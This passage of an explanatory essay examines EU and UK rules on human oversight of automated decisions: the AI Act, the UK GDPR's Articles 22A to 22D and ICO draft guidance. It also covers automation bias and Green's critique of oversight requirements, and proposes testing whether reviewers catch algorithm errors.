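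Either reading would be difficult to enforce, because one wrong decision rarely proves automation bias. The reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the information given to reviewers and the time stamps on their decisions. Time stamps would be strong evidence against a doctor who signs a denial every 1.2 seconds, but would reveal little about an officer who spent five minutes on a file and then deferred to the score.

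An expert may not know what the right decision was. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider considers its system fair if it selects every group at a rate at least 80% as high as that of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The reviewer has to decide whether such a small difference is unfair, and EU discrimination law does not necessarily use the provider's threshold. Nobody can show that automation bias stopped the reviewer from intervening without knowing whether the reviewer should have intervened.

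A system in a listed area may escape these duties if its provider judges that it is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier regard this as a gap in protection, because people can still defer to a system that is only meant to support them. The participants who gave up correct judgements about heart sounds had also completed their own assessment first. But a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and this rule should cover most risk scores.

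The Act's attention to automation bias could also lead reviewers to override AI too often. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, so a provider might design a system that encourages overrides. If the AI is right 95% of the time, many of the extra overrides could be mistakes, and the people affected would bear the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier think lawmakers may have accepted this deliberately, preferring human errors to a transfer of power to machines. They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to the current state of research, including research on other biases. The requirements could then change with the evidence, but the evidence on remedies is still patchy.

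Full compliance with the Act would not guarantee that a decision counts as human under the GDPR. A bank could train its officers, warn them about automation bias and give them an override button. If they still relied strongly on the score, it could count as a solely automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment.

### Britain's more permissive rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK version replaced Article 22. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox sums up the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

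The UK GDPR's chapter *Rights of the data subject* defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may generally take such decisions, even significant ones, without showing that a contract requires them, though tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. For every significant decision taken this way, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision, let them make their case, provide human intervention if they want it, and let them contest the outcome.

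| Rules | Pre-deployment review | Review before effect | Review after effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Not covered | Takes the decision outside the article if meaningful | Right to human intervention, if the organisation relies on a contract or consent |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider designs the system for oversight | Deployer assigns competent people with authority | Deployer monitors the system, but these articles give no right of appeal |
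| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Not covered | Takes the decision outside the safeguards if meaningful | Right to human intervention for all significant solely automated decisions |

British law therefore relies more on review after a decision takes effect, and Article 22C does not put the decision on hold while the person waits. This works better for a refused loan than for a suspended account, because delay does more harm to somebody who has lost an income.

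Under Article 22D, a government minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define certain kinds of cases as having or lacking meaningful human involvement. These regulations could give organisations certainty, but they could also classify a weak form of review as meaningful without anyone having tested it.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these articles. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to change it. They should understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and consider the relevant data behind the decision. They should do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough.

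Under this guidance, the person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because it happens long before any particular decision. Amsterdam's bias testing, however careful, would therefore not have turned an automatic decision about an applicant into a human one.

The draft sets no minimum time for a review, which makes some sense because a straightforward file may need two minutes and a complicated one an hour. But a reviewer who has to consider the relevant data needs enough time to read it. The ICO advises organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

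In one of the draft's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, but the example is not detailed enough to distinguish a manager who knows that the lifts were broken that week from one who signs every warning the system suggests.

The ICO also separates machine decisions from simple rules that people have set in advance. A shop's payment terminal that rejects a certain type of card is applying a decision the shop has already made. This distinction makes sense for cards, but organisations could use it to argue that some harmful systems are excluded. Robodebt, for example, used a simple averaging rule that officials had chosen. It would probably still be covered, because it evaluated each person's income and the draft lists penalties and tax liabilities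 among significant decisions. But the harm came from the rule's simplicity, so a test that treats simple rules more leniently needs careful limits.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) uses "human involvement" for review before a decision takes effect and "human intervention" for review afterwards, at the person's request. The reviewer who intervenes must be qualified and have access to the original facts and any new evidence the person sends. The organisation has a month to respond, and can take up to two more for complex or multiple requests, so the applicant who needs a van could lose her new customer while she waits.

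The ICO also advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a faulty system. This is useful, but a low number of successful challenges does not prove that the system works, because people may leave many wrong decisions unchallenged, as the insurance cases showed.

This guidance is not yet final. The consultation has closed, and the ICO's *Technology* list of guidance in development gives "Winter 2026" as the publication date. The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September with the same powers, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. On 13 November the new body's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance "forthcoming". The earlier version remains available until the new guidance is published. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*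 (2026) says the new guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

### Employers who did not realise that the computer was deciding

The ICO published a report on recruitment on the same day as the draft, after speaking to about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*, the ICO found that employers often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight. It also found uneven safeguards, poor transparency and weak risk assessments.

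The findings show that a legal distinction between automated and human decisions can fail in practice when employers misjudge which kind they are making. A rejected candidate who hears that a recruiter made the decision has no reason to ask for human intervention. The employers were not a random sample, so the findings do not show how common the problem is across the country.

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes two ways for employers to comply. They can accept that the tool makes the decision and provide the safeguards, or redesign the process so that a person is meaningfully involved. The more permissive British rule may make it easier for employers to admit that a computer rejects candidates, because they usually no longer face a ban and only have to explain decisions and reconsider some of them. Under the EU rule,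 the same practice could be unlawful, which gives employers more reason to pretend that a recruiter is deciding.

### Whether these rules legitimise review that does not work

A deeper objection is that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world, including the GDPR, Canada's requirement that people make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and a Washington State law requiring meaningful human review of some decisions involving facial recognition. He concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require.

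His main argument is that when critics object that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, lawmakers respond by allowing it as long as a person oversees it. If that person cannot correct its faults, the agency ends up using a bad algorithm that looks safe. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision, much as in Elish's "moral crumple zones".

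A made-up example shows how this could happen even when review helps. An agency's staff make mistakes in 8% of cases. It considers an algorithm that is wrong in 12%, and the law allows it if somebody reviews each decision. The reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the right answers. The error formula gives

0.12 × 0.6 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 0.09

The reviewer has removed a quarter of the algorithm's errors, but people are still worse off than before the agency bought it. The review rule did harm if the agency would have dropped the algorithm without a reviewer, but it prevented some errors if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway. Green's argument therefore depends on what agencies would do without such rules, which is difficult to establish.

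His summary of the evidence also now seems a little too pessimistic. The staff at Allegheny County's hotline caught many wrong scores, and the judge in Dane County seems to have done better than the tool. Reviewers can help when they have good information that the algorithm lacks. But the objection still holds, because few of these laws require an organisation to show that its reviewers have such information and use it well.

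Green is writing about people who review an algorithm's output as a decision is made. Rights to human intervention afterwards have a different weakness, because people who have already been harmed must ask for it. They have to learn that a computer made the decision, suspect that it was wrong and have the energy to challenge it. If few people do, an organisation can comply with Article 22C and leave most of its mistakes uncorrected. Most patients did not appeal their insurance denials, and a refused applicant who has just lost a home or a job may be no better able to appeal.

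### Dignity, accountability and being heard

There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Green acknowledges that governments also want to respect people's dignity, and that some decisions need judgement about individual circumstances that fixed rules cannot provide. He cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Involving a person can also mean that someone has to give reasons and answer for the result.

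On this view, a review could be worthwhile even if it left the error rate unchanged. A woman who loses her appeal may still reasonably value having somebody read her letter and explain the refusal. The law similarly entitles a defendant to a hearing even when the evidence is overwhelming.

That reasoning best supports review after a decision takes effect, when the person can put their case to somebody and get an answer. It gives much weaker support to having an officer check a file before the bank sends its letter, since the applicant may never know that the officer exists. It doesn't support a signature given in a second, because ignoring the evidence shows the person no more respect than leaving the decision to the computer, and it would be unfair to hold a reviewer accountable for a decision they had no time to understand.

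Treating people with dignity does not make up for inaccurate decisions when the stakes are high. Someone wrongly refused medical care would probably prefer the care to a courteous hearing. A legislature that wants review for the sake of dignity should therefore give people a right to be heard, without assuming that hearings will also make decisions more accurate.

### Making institutions prove that oversight works

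Green would let governments use some algorithms with human oversight, but would put the burden of proof on the agency before it uses one. The agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. Adding a human reviewer should not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy. The agency would also need evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves on the decisions people make without it. It would then publish this justification and could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

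This would mean checking before deployment how well reviewers perform, rather than assuming it. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise suggest that testing an oversight arrangement for automation bias could become a "gold standard", though they doubt European lawmakers would require such an expensive measure for every high-risk system.

A basic test need not be very expensive. An agency could give its reviewers 500 closed cases with known answers, including 100 in which the algorithm was wrong. At ten minutes per case, the test would take about 83 hours. If reviewers caught 60 of the 100 errors, the agency would know *d* to within about ten percentage points. The agency could estimate *f* from the other 400 cases. Finding cases with reliable answers would often be harder than paying for the reviewers' time.

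The results would probably overstate how well the reviewers perform, because they would know they were being tested and would see an error in every fifth case. Public approval also has limits, because councillors may lack the expertise to question a technical report, and an agency under pressure to save money has an interest in writing a favourable one. An outside body could choose the cases and run the test.

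Green's proposal could also delay good algorithms. If existing staff are inaccurate or biased, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers, people remain subject to their decisions while the agency waits for approval. The agency should therefore evaluate its current process in the same way as the algorithm, so that the public can compare them.

Evidence collected beforehand can turn out to be wrong, as it did when Amsterdam moved from tests to a pilot. Approval could therefore expire after a set period, perhaps a year, unless planted cases and random audits showed that reviewers were still catching errors in live use. If it expired, the agency would have to stop using the system until it had fixed the problem, without waiting for people harmed by the system to complain.
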